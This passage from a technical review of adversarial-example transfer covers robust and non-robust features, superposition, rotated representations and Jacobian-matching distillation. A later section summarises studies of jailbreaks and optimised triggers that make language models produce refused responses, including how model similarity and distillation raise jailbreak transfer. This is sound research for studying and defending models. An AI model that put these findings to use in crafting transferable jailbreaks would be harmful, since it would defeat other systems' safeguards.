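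He then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not among the ten, and counted a perturbation as successful only if the network predicted the target class. He also repeated the shifted-label experiment with both attacks. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the perturbed images gave clean test images their true label, and how often it gave them the shifted one.

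| Attack and limit | Fools its own network | Targeted transfer | Learned: true labels | Learned: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Targeted transfer almost disappears, although the attack still succeeds nearly every time on the network used to create it. A network trained on the perturbed images also no longer learns the original task. It learns to match the visible content to the shifted labels, so its accuracy on the true labels falls below chance.

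The split of a gradient into a shared component c and a model-specific component r helps explain why the attacker loses so little. Nakkiran mentions a simpler variant that works well for small limits. It takes the attacked network's gradient for the target class and subtracts the average of the other ten networks' gradients for that class. The shared component cancels, leaving r minus the average of ten other model-specific components. To first order, this direction has an expected cosine of zero with the gradient of a new network. Its cosine with the attacked network's own gradient is about

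√( V / (‖c‖² + V) ) / √1.1,

where V is the average squared length of r, and the 1.1 accounts for the noise in an average of ten networks. At the signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 that Woerl and colleagues measured for one set of networks, this comes to 0.82. The attack then needs only about 1.2 times the budget of a direct one, so an attacker can do without the shared part.

A useful provenance test needs perturbations that seldom fool reference models. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled a new network in the intended way at most 1.7% of the time. He did not test distilled copies, so it remains open whether they would inherit the original network's weakness to these perturbations.

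In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues stress that a network trained on their shifted-label set follows the perturbations more than the visible content. Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD qualify this. In his L-infinity experiment, the network gave the shifted label more often than the true one (40.4% versus 23.7%), so it followed the visible content more. Which one has more influence evidently depends on the attack and the training setup.

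### Vulnerability without a vulnerable pattern

Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data have no small pattern for an attack to reverse. Every image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9.

He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to reverse its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. A likely reason is that a black image with the wrong label differs from other black images only in its noise, so the network has to become extremely sensitive to tiny differences to memorise that label.

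Both the pixel noise and the wrong labels are necessary for the effect. The example shows that overfitting alone can make a network vulnerable, but fewer than one in ten labels in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are obviously wrong, so it doesn't show how much of the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers comes from overfitting. Nakkiran also didn't report whether the perturbations transfer between networks trained on this noisy, partly mislabelled data. Networks that memorise the same wrong labels might share some weaknesses, so an error caused by overfitting is not necessarily specific to one network.

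Engstrom and colleagues accept both of Nakkiran's results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the effects of overfitting would not remove the vulnerability. They also count his non-transferable perturbations as support for their explanation of transfer, because a network cannot learn the task from those perturbations. When they added his set to their comparison of learning and transfer, it fell close to the trend of the five architectures.

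### Problems with the definition

Nakkiran considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty. For any robust feature, one can define another function that has the same values on all natural images but changes abruptly right next to them. This function counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though it adds no information about the data. Whether a dataset has non-robust features then depends on which functions one allows as features, and in practice on what the networks can learn.

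Goh found a similar problem with mixtures of robust and useless features. Suppose a robust feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and it is added to an unrelated feature that an attack can shift by three standard deviations. After rescaling, the sum has a correlation of 0.57 with the label, and the attack can shift it by about 2.1 standard deviations. The sum therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though only its robust part helps predict the label.

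Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows this, but point out that the shifted-label experiment rules it out as the main explanation. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part, so the useful part would still indicate the old class, and a network trained on the perturbed images would learn the wrong labels. Goh agrees that the experiment distinguishes the two cases. It is therefore better evidence than the definition it is based on.

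A strict division between robust and non-robust features may also be too simple. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the two are entangled and that robust features are more universal. Slightly robust networks, which are trained to ignore the most fragile patterns, are among the best sources of transferable perturbations, which suggests that transfer doesn't depend only on those patterns. Features probably range from fragile to robust, and the most fragile ones are more likely to differ between networks.

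### Other training objectives

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, which found poor transfer between networks trained with different objectives, also tests whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels, by matching views of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. Each network is trained on images that contain only robust or only non-robust features, and a linear classifier on top of it then has to identify the classes. The score is this classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same procedure with ordinary images. Across these three objectives and training with labels, the lowest score on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

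The paper also extracts non-robust features from networks trained without labels. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy (chance is 10%) of a new network that learns from these features under each objective.

| Objective of the attacked network | New network: labels | Matching views | Hidden patches | Removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching views | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Hidden patches | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
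| Removing noise | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

In each row, the features help most when the new network has the same objective as the attacked one. Different attack losses do not fully explain why perturbations transfer poorly between networks with different objectives. Transfer was still poor between two ResNet-50s with different objectives when every attack raised the same cross-entropy loss, computed with a linear classifier on top of each network. In contrast, perturbations transferred well among three architectures trained with labels.

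The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That description is reasonable, but it does little to weaken the useful-features explanation of transfer between ordinary classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, and training without labels gives a network no particular incentive to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. For instance, when a network is trained to fill in hidden patches, its loss barely rises if it ignores a change of two or three levels on the 0-to-255 scale. The results mainly limit the explanation to networks with similar objectives, which are also the networks between which perturbations transfer well.

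Usefulness also depends on the data. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). On blurred, noisy or otherwise altered test images, their accuracy usually fell to just above chance. Mouton and colleagues did not use a shifted-label set, so some of the accuracy on unaltered images may come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations.

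Non-robust features help networks classify unaltered photographs on average, but not in every case. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images that robust networks classify better than standard networks do, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these images.

### A retest with attacks of different sizes

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent retest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.0% with the random-label set and 33.4% with the shifted-label set. With Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations, these figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. Both original findings therefore hold up, although the shifted-label accuracy is about ten percentage points lower than Ilyas and colleagues reported.

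Crawford and colleagues then measured how often an ordinary PGD attack finds a model-specific error. For each attacked network, they trained four more with different seeds and compared the four networks' average outputs on the original and perturbed images. They divided the distance between these two outputs by the typical distance for clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the average output as much as a real change of class does, and a score near 0 means that it barely changes the output. The table shows the share of successful perturbations with a score below 0.1 for networks trained in three ways.

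| L-infinity limit | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

They conclude that weak attacks often exploit errors of one network, whereas stronger attacks mostly change features of the data. The trend is clear, but a very small perturbation can also score low because its shared component is too weak to change the other networks' outputs much. A transferred perturbation usually needs several times the budget of a direct one. So the table probably overstates how many small perturbations are purely model-specific.

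A comparison at a fixed limit avoids this problem. Crawford and colleagues perturbed images with a limit of 16/255, then applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's class 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to their original class 85.7% of the time. The two kinds of perturbation therefore differ in more than size, and Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations depend on precise pixel positions and values.

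The loss also curves more sharply around the non-transferable examples. This may be why sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flat regions of the loss, reduces the share of low scores. The method did not make the useful features more robust. The average L2 change needed to alter them was 0.38 with or without it, but 1.61 after adversarial training. The link between curvature and transfer fits the work of Zhang and colleagues, who found that perturbations from smoother source networks transferred better.

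The retest by Crawford and colleagues gives less support to another claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that the data, and not only the training method, cause the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set from the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on it gave a partly robust network. It classified 48.2% of images correctly when perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a standard network. In the retest, a network trained this way scored only 2.0% under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Most of the successful perturbations also affected the other networks, which suggests that the network had still learned non-robust features, and that a training set cannot determine which features a network learns from it.

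### Which perturbations each explanation covers

Useful features best explain transfer when both networks learned the same task from labels and the perturbation makes the target network predict the attacker's chosen class. Ordinary PGD with a limit of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 produces many such perturbations, and new networks can learn the task from them. The explanation fits less well when the target predicts a different wrong class from the source, as Waseda and colleagues often observed. It is unnecessary when a perturbation is so large that it simply damages the image.

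Model-specific errors explain the perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer to other networks, and probably much of what very weak attacks find. An ordinary attack follows the whole gradient, so a single perturbation usually contains both useful features and model-specific errors. Crawford and colleagues likewise expect a continuous range between the two.

Neither explanation covers directions that networks share but that are useless for the task. Networks with the same architecture and training recipe might all be sensitive to some pattern unrelated to the labels. A perturbation along that pattern would transfer, even though a new network could learn nothing about the task from it. BenShmuel's finding that adversarial directions move closer together after one training step, while accuracy is still at chance, makes this plausible. Nakkiran's attack cannot test this possibility,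 because it removes everything the networks share, useful or not. The score used by Crawford and colleagues cannot either, because it counts any effect on other networks as a change to useful features. A better test would be to look for perturbations that transfer well but from which a new network cannot learn the task. If these were common, useful features would explain much less of transfer than Ilyas and colleagues suppose.

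## Similar internal representations as an explanation of transfer

The useful-features explanation covers what a perturbation changes in the data, but not why two networks that learn the same features should react alike when an attacker shifts many of those features slightly at once. One possible reason is that the networks also represent the features in similar ways. A hidden layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. If separately trained networks develop the same overlaps, the same perturbation should work on both.

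### Superposition

A hidden layer outputs m numbers, its *activations*, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. Many researchers who study the inner workings of networks assume that each property of the input, such as the presence of fur, corresponds to a direction in this space, and they call these properties features. The term is broader here than in Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because a feature need not predict the label.

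A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but if m is large, it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which they call *superposition*. The features' directions then overlap. This does little harm as long as few features occur in the same input, but an attacker can make many of them occur weakly at the same time.

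Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress artificial features and then reconstruct them. Without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on the input features with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but superposition makes the weights more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). Suppose that 400 other features each overlap with the first by 0.1. Moving each of them by 0.01 in the right direction changes the first output by 400 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.4. The small changes add up as they do in a linear classifier with many pixels, but here the small weights are a side effect of storing more features than the network has dimensions. In these networks, vulnerability to adversarial perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed.

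Elhage and colleagues also speculated about how superposition could explain transfer. The arrangement of features in a network depends partly on which features tend to occur together. If this dependence is strong, networks trained on similar data should develop similar overlaps between features.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to decide which of two features is stronger, and also stores a third feature for some other purpose. It has only two hidden dimensions and uses the directions

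v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, −0.71).

An input with feature strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃ produces the activations h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. The network scores feature i as vᵢ·h, so its answer depends on the sign of

(v₁ − v₂)·h = x₁ − x₂ + 1.41x₃.

The last term is interference from the third feature. For the input (0.8, 1, 0) the difference is −0.2, and the network's output correctly identifies feature 2 as stronger. The attacker's best direction is proportional to the weights (1, −1, 1.41), so the largest push goes to the third feature, which is irrelevant to the comparison. A perturbation of length 0.1 in this direction changes the input to (0.85, 0.95, 0.07) and brings the difference to zero. A slightly longer one changes the output, although feature 2 is still clearly stronger. In a network with three hidden dimensions and no overlap, the output would change only once feature 1 was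 actually stronger.

Whether this perturbation transfers to a second network depends on where that network stores the third feature. The table shows the result of applying it to three networks that store the first two features identically.

| Direction of the third feature | Weights on x₁, x₂, x₃ | Cosine with the first network's gradient | Difference after the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, −0.71), as in the first network | (1, −1, 1.41) | 1 | 0 |
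| (0.71, 0.71) | (1, −1, 0) | 0.71 | −0.1 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | (1, −1, −1.41) | 0 | −0.2 |

In the last row, the interference exactly cancels the rest of the perturbation, so the attack has no effect. The first two arrangements come from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025), which uses them to show that two networks with the same number of features and dimensions can have different weaknesses.

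Rotating all of a network's vectors by the same angle doesn't change their overlaps, so the weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ stay the same and the perturbation transfers perfectly. Stevinson and colleagues prove this for any linear network of this kind.

Overlap doesn't always create a weakness, though. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, every pair overlaps equally, and the difference between the first two scores becomes 1.5(x₁ − x₂), which doesn't depend on the third feature. An attacker needs a feature that overlaps more with one answer than with the other, so the amount of superposition alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is.

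### Tests in synthetic networks

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on a larger version of this task. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and computes the class scores from them. Because the correct answer can be recomputed after an attack, a perturbation counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer and leaves the correct one unchanged.

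The theory predicts that the best perturbation for raising class b above class a is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where W is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. PGD perturbations had an average cosine of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. These figures are less impressive than they look. In a linear network the predicted direction is simply the input gradient of the difference between the two scores, which PGD more or less follows by design.

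In a control experiment, when the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When the hidden layer had two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

Stevinson and colleagues varied which classes tended to be active together in the training data. They compared the class overlaps of networks trained from different seeds, then tested each network's perturbations on the others. The similarity figures below are correlations between two networks' sets of overlaps, for 6 classes in 2 dimensions.

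| Classes that tend to be active together | Similarity of overlaps between seeds | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours in a ring of all the classes | 0.92 | 98% |

Without correlations, many arrangements solve the task equally well, so networks trained from different seeds learn different ones. The ring determines the arrangement almost completely, except for a rotation. This supports the conjecture by Elhage and colleagues, at least for small linear networks.

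In such networks the overlaps also determine the input gradients, so similar geometry and high gradient agreement are nearly the same thing. The experiment adds that gradients might agree because correlations in the data force the networks into similar arrangements. It does not fully isolate that cause, because changing the correlations also changes the inputs on which the networks are attacked.

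### Superposition in image classifiers

Real classifiers often have too few dimensions to represent every class without overlap. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations. To test whether this overlap shapes attacks on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores.

An attack that makes a network classify a truck as a car also changes the scores of other classes. In one example, it lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects well when ten CIFAR-10 classes shared two dimensions, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Lower accuracy does not account for this pattern. The two-dimensional version classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly,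 compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, but the pattern also appeared in ResNet-50s, which classified 94.5% correctly with two dimensions and 97.2% with ten. Their correlations were 0.80 and 0.33. In the transformers, a strong penalty on large weights had much the same effect as a narrow layer, making the activations occupy fewer dimensions and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

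Another of their measurements fits the superposition account less well. Under attacks limited to 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that narrow layers do not make networks fragile merely by reducing their capacity. But it also means giving every class its own dimension provided almost no protection. If superposition makes the wider networks vulnerable, it must occur in earlier layers, where nobody has a list of the features.

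The overlaps between classes were very similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Input gradients can still disagree, because they depend on both the class directions and how all the earlier layers turn pixels into activations, and those layers may differ even if the last ones match. This may explain why the input gradients of separately trained image classifiers can agree so little. The transfer rates of 5% to 98% come only from the synthetic networks.

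The similarity between seeds disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to nearly 100%, and the classes ended up about equally far apart, in an order that varied from run to run. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the earlier networks had similar arrangements because the same pairs of classes were hard for them to tell apart. If shared class overlaps are a main cause of transfer, perturbations should transfer less well between these more accurate networks, which could be tested.

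*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, from August 2025, reports experiments that change superposition and robustness in turn. In small networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, which again shows that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

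For a real network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the paper could vary only robustness, which it did by comparing versions with different amounts of adversarial training. It estimated superposition indirectly with a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of feature directions. The autoencoder made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which the paper interprets as less superposition. The errors could also be smaller because the more robust networks' activations occupy fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild, yet Stevinson and colleagues found the strongest interference under those conditions.

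At the last stage of the network, the autoencoders also detected 2.8 times as many active features in PGD images as in clean ones, as one would expect if attacks work by pushing many overlapping features. But the number barely changed at that stage for sign-gradient images. No one can yet remove superposition from a real network without changing anything else, so the paper cannot show how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes. It mentions that superposition might explain transfer, but does not test this.

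### The same function with rotated activations

Two networks can have similar overlaps without having similar activations. They can also give identical answers to every input while representing those inputs in unrelated coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* uses this possibility to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't.

Let φ(x) be a network's hidden activations for the input x, and let its output be f(x) = w·φ(x). Build a second network with a rotation matrix Q, for which QᵀQ = I, by replacing φ(x) with Qφ(x) and w with Qw. Rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged, so

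(Qw)·(Qφ(x)) = w·φ(x) = f(x).

The two networks compute the same function f. If an attacker adds δ to the input x, both outputs become f(x + δ), so transfer is perfect.

Now suppose the attacker instead adds a vector η directly to the hidden activations. The first network's output changes by w·η and the second's by (Qw)·η. The most effective η of a given length points along w, and the share of its effect that survives in the second network is

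w·(Qw) / ‖w‖²,

the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. In the three-feature example, the direction that decides the answer is v₁ − v₂ = (1, −1). A hidden shift of (0.1, −0.1) raises the difference between the scores by 0.2. After a quarter turn the deciding direction is (1, 1), and the same shift has no effect at all.

In high dimensions, a random rotation nearly always has this result. With 4,096 hidden dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/64 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. An attacker who knows Q can align the two spaces by using Qη, which restores the attack because (Qw)·(Qη) = w·η. It also follows that outputs alone do not reveal a network's hidden coordinates, which limits how well hidden-space transfer could serve as evidence of distillation.

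Elhage and colleagues point out that an activation function such as ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, makes the individual neurons special. Rotating a hidden layer with such an activation function would therefore usually change the network's function. Reordering its neurons would not affect the output, but a different order is enough to make a hidden shift from one network act on the wrong neurons in another.

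The paper examines four settings. The first is theoretical and uses functionally identical linear models like those above. The second and third are ImageNet classifiers and language models, where attacks on hidden activations failed to transfer. The fourth is vision-language models, where text attacks transferred but image attacks did not. Aligning the models' representation spaces allowed the image attacks on vision-language models and the hidden-activation attacks on language models to transfer.

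The proposed explanation for vision-language models is that text enters through a shared vocabulary of tokens, whereas each model has its own component for converting images into the language model's internal space. An attack on the image would then behave like an attack on hidden activations. This is plausible, but pixels are a shared input for both vision-language models and ordinary classifiers. Classifiers also convert pixels into their own activations, yet perturbations often transfer between them. So the distinction between input and hidden space cannot explain whether attacks transfer without some measure of how well the models' internal spaces are aligned.

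The rotation argument also does not explain why perturbations transfer between independently trained classifiers. In the derivation, input perturbations carry over because the two networks compute the same function. Separately trained networks compute different functions, so an explanation of transfer must show why their responses to small input changes agree to the extent that they do. The argument better explains why hidden-space attacks fail.

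### Similarity and transfer between language models

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) also looked for a link between representations and transfer, in 20 open-weight language models. It studied *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give responses it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the source model and if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways.

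*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found strong transfer between some dissimilar models but no weak transfer between very similar ones. High similarity looked sufficient for transfer in this sample, but evidently wasn't necessary. Models from the same family also often share training data or ancestry, which could raise both similarity and transfer.

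To test whether the correlation is causal, Angell and colleagues trained a student model on a teacher model's responses to harmless prompts. This made their representations more similar and increased transfer between them, even though the training included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The result is the best evidence so far that some form of similarity between language models causes transfer. That similarity may not be in their representations, because distillation also makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's, and the hidden layers may become more similar as a by-product.

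Other results show much less transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested *triggers* on 13 open models. Triggers are pieces of text that a computer search has optimised against particular models, and they transferred poorly and inconsistently to others. Triggers optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not reliably work even on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

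Earlier work reported that such triggers transfer widely. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of that work with similar results, and concluded that the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of target models. The triggers worked on several models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning on examples. They had almost no effect on six models trained with preference optimisation, which adjusts a model according to judgements of which responses are better.

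Those six models were hard to attack even directly. On the larger Llama 2 model, triggers optimised against it raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of only four percentage points. Low transfer to such a target is little indication of whether it resembles the source, just as a robust image classifier can resist a perturbation that aligns well with the classifier's own gradient. The failures between the two Llama 2 models are therefore weak evidence against the finding of Angell and colleagues. They also found that similarity helps little unless the jailbreak is strong on its source model.

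Transfer probably also depends on the kind of attack. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks in natural language transfer far more often than those written in ciphers, and they attribute the difference to the cipher jailbreaks' reliance on quirks of individual models. A trigger fitted closely to one model may also depend on such quirks. Kurakin and colleagues suspected something similar of iterative attacks on image classifiers.

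## Training a student to match its teacher's Jacobian

*Jacobian matching* trains a student to imitate its teacher's derivatives as well as its outputs, because similar outputs do not guarantee similar derivatives. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) compared the image generator SDXL with SDXL-Lightning, a faster model distilled from it, on 100 text prompts. In every visual style, the models' Jacobians differed more than their outputs in relative terms, and the output difference did not predict the Jacobian difference. This matters when optimising an input by following the student's gradients.

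### What derivatives add

A function's derivatives at a point show how its output changes nearby, which the output value alone does not. For example, you can determine a cubic polynomial from its values at four points, or from its values and slopes at two. For a classifier with 100 classes and 3,072 input coordinates, the teacher's output on one image is 100 numbers, and its Jacobian adds 307,200 derivatives.

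*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) uses the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks to explain why derivatives should reduce the data a student needs. On one linear piece, each output depends on d + 1 unknown numbers, where d is the number of input coordinates. One output value gives one equation for these numbers, but a value and a gradient together determine all of them. If the pieces were independent, a student trained with gradients would need only 1/(d + 1) as much data. The real saving is harder to calculate because the pieces share weights and their edges move during training.

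For a teacher T and a student S with Jacobians J_T and J_S, the loss is

Σᵢ [ ℓ(S(xᵢ), T(xᵢ)) + ℓ₁(J_S(xᵢ), J_T(xᵢ)) ],

where ℓ measures the difference in outputs and ℓ₁ the difference in derivatives. The general version also includes higher derivatives. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on both their values and their derivatives.

Full Jacobians are expensive to compute, because each of the k outputs needs its own backward pass through the network. Czarnecki and colleagues instead draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry per output, and match the gradients of the single numbers v·S(x) and v·T(x). If A = J_S − J_T, the squared difference between these gradients is ‖vᵀA‖². It contains products vᵢvⱼ, which average 0 when i and j differ and 1/k when they are equal, so

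E‖vᵀA‖² = ‖A‖² / k,

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. On average, the shortcut therefore penalises the whole Jacobian difference. If the entries of v are +1 or −1 at random, the factor 1/k disappears. *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (2025) uses that version of the identity to keep a student's own Jacobian small, with a single random vector per training step.

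One doesn't have to compute the full Jacobian before projecting it, because one can first combine the outputs into v·S(x) and then differentiate that one number. Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks*, mistakenly object that the Jacobian must be computed first.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the loss on seven standard functions of a few variables, with 20, 100 or 10,000 training points. It greatly reduced the test error on six, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps. With few training points, the slope at each point is a poor guide to the function's overall shape, and matching the slopes made the student worse. With enough points, matching them helped there too.

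They also distilled networks that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders into smaller ones. On held-out episodes, the students trained with derivatives chose the same actions as their teachers more often, especially when training data was scarce. The gain was small on Pong. These tests did not measure game scores.

### Matching outputs on noisy inputs

Adding noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect as matching Jacobians. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed this for squared error and small Gaussian noise. Let Dᵢ(x) = Tᵢ(x) − Sᵢ(x) be the difference between the teacher and the student in output i. Add noise ξ, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For small noise,

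Dᵢ(x + ξ) ≈ Dᵢ(x) + ξ·∇Dᵢ(x).

Squaring this gives

Dᵢ(x)² + 2Dᵢ(x) ξ·∇Dᵢ(x) + (ξ·∇Dᵢ(x))².

The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, the products of different noise coordinates also average to zero, which leaves σ²‖∇Dᵢ(x)‖². Summing over the outputs gives

E‖T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ)‖² ≈ ‖T(x) − S(x)‖² + σ²‖J_T(x) − J_S(x)‖².

Suppose a teacher and a student, each with one input and one output, both give 3 at some point, but the teacher's slope there is 2 and the student's is −1. The ordinary loss at this point is zero. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the input makes the average loss 0.01 × 3² = 0.09, where 3 is the difference between the slopes, so training corrects the student's slope.

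Srinivas and Fleuret's expansion omits the term σ² Σᵢ Dᵢ(x) tr(Hᵢ), which is of the same order in σ as the Jacobian term, so for curved functions the remaining error is generally of order σ², not σ⁴ as they state. Here Dᵢ is the difference between the two networks' i-th outputs, Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of Dᵢ, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The omitted term vanishes if the outputs already match, or if both networks are linear over the range of the noise. ReLU networks meet the second condition only when the noise is too small to move an image onto another linear piece.

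The equivalence also holds only on average over many noise draws. One noisy copy of an image tests the Jacobian along a single direction in the 3,072-dimensional input space, which gives 100 numbers for a 100-class network, while one random projection of the kind used in Sobolev training gives 3,072.

### How the gain depends on the amount of data

Srinivas and Fleuret tested Jacobian matching on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their teacher, a nine-layer network trained on all 50,000 training images, had a test accuracy of 64.8%. The student had four layers and was trained on 1 to 500 images per class. To save computation, they matched only one row of the Jacobian, the gradient of the correct class's output. The table shows the student's test accuracy.

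| Images per class | Labels only | Labels and outputs | Labels, outputs and Jacobian | Gain from the Jacobian (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 12.1% | 13.8% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 13.9% | 27.0% | 33.4% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 5.6 |
| 50 | 37.6% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 44.9% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 1.5 |
| 500 (all) | 54.3% | 56.7% | 54.6% | −2.1 |

With 100 images per class, the student came within two points of the accuracy of one trained on labels alone with five times as many images. Most of the improvement over label-only training came from matching the teacher's outputs. With the full dataset, the Jacobian term reduced accuracy. A small student may be unable to match both the outputs and the derivatives of a larger network everywhere, so that matching derivatives interferes with learning the task once data is plentiful. Srinivas and Fleuret did not test this explanation.

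In deeper networks the Jacobian loss was hard to reduce, and training failed to lower it when they distilled a 34-layer ImageNet network into a nine-layer student for recognising indoor scenes. They suspect that the training signal fades because it has to pass through both the forward computation and the gradient computation. They switched to matching the gradients of summary maps taken from intermediate layers. During training, the Jacobian loss fell by 26% for the shallowest pair of layers but by only 1% for the deepest pair. Adding this term to output matching raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, both with five images per class and with the full dataset.

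Jafari and colleagues avoid the Jacobian loss by moving training images to places where the student and teacher disagree. They repeatedly take a step along

∇ₓ‖S(x) − T(x)‖² = 2(J_S − J_T)ᵀ(S(x) − T(x)),

then train the student on the teacher's outputs at the new points. As the formula shows, the step is zero wherever the outputs already agree, even if the Jacobians differ, so the method depends on some initial disagreement. On MNIST, a student with only five hidden units reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for ordinary distillation with random noise added to the images. The teacher scored 98.1%. Directions chosen from the two networks' gradients were thus more useful here than random ones.

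The method also works on text, where two models represent the same word with different vectors. Jafari and colleagues use the two vocabularies' vectors to compute a matrix that translates a shifted student vector into the teacher's space. They report an average gain of 1.5% on a standard set of language tasks.

### Copying the gradients of a robust teacher

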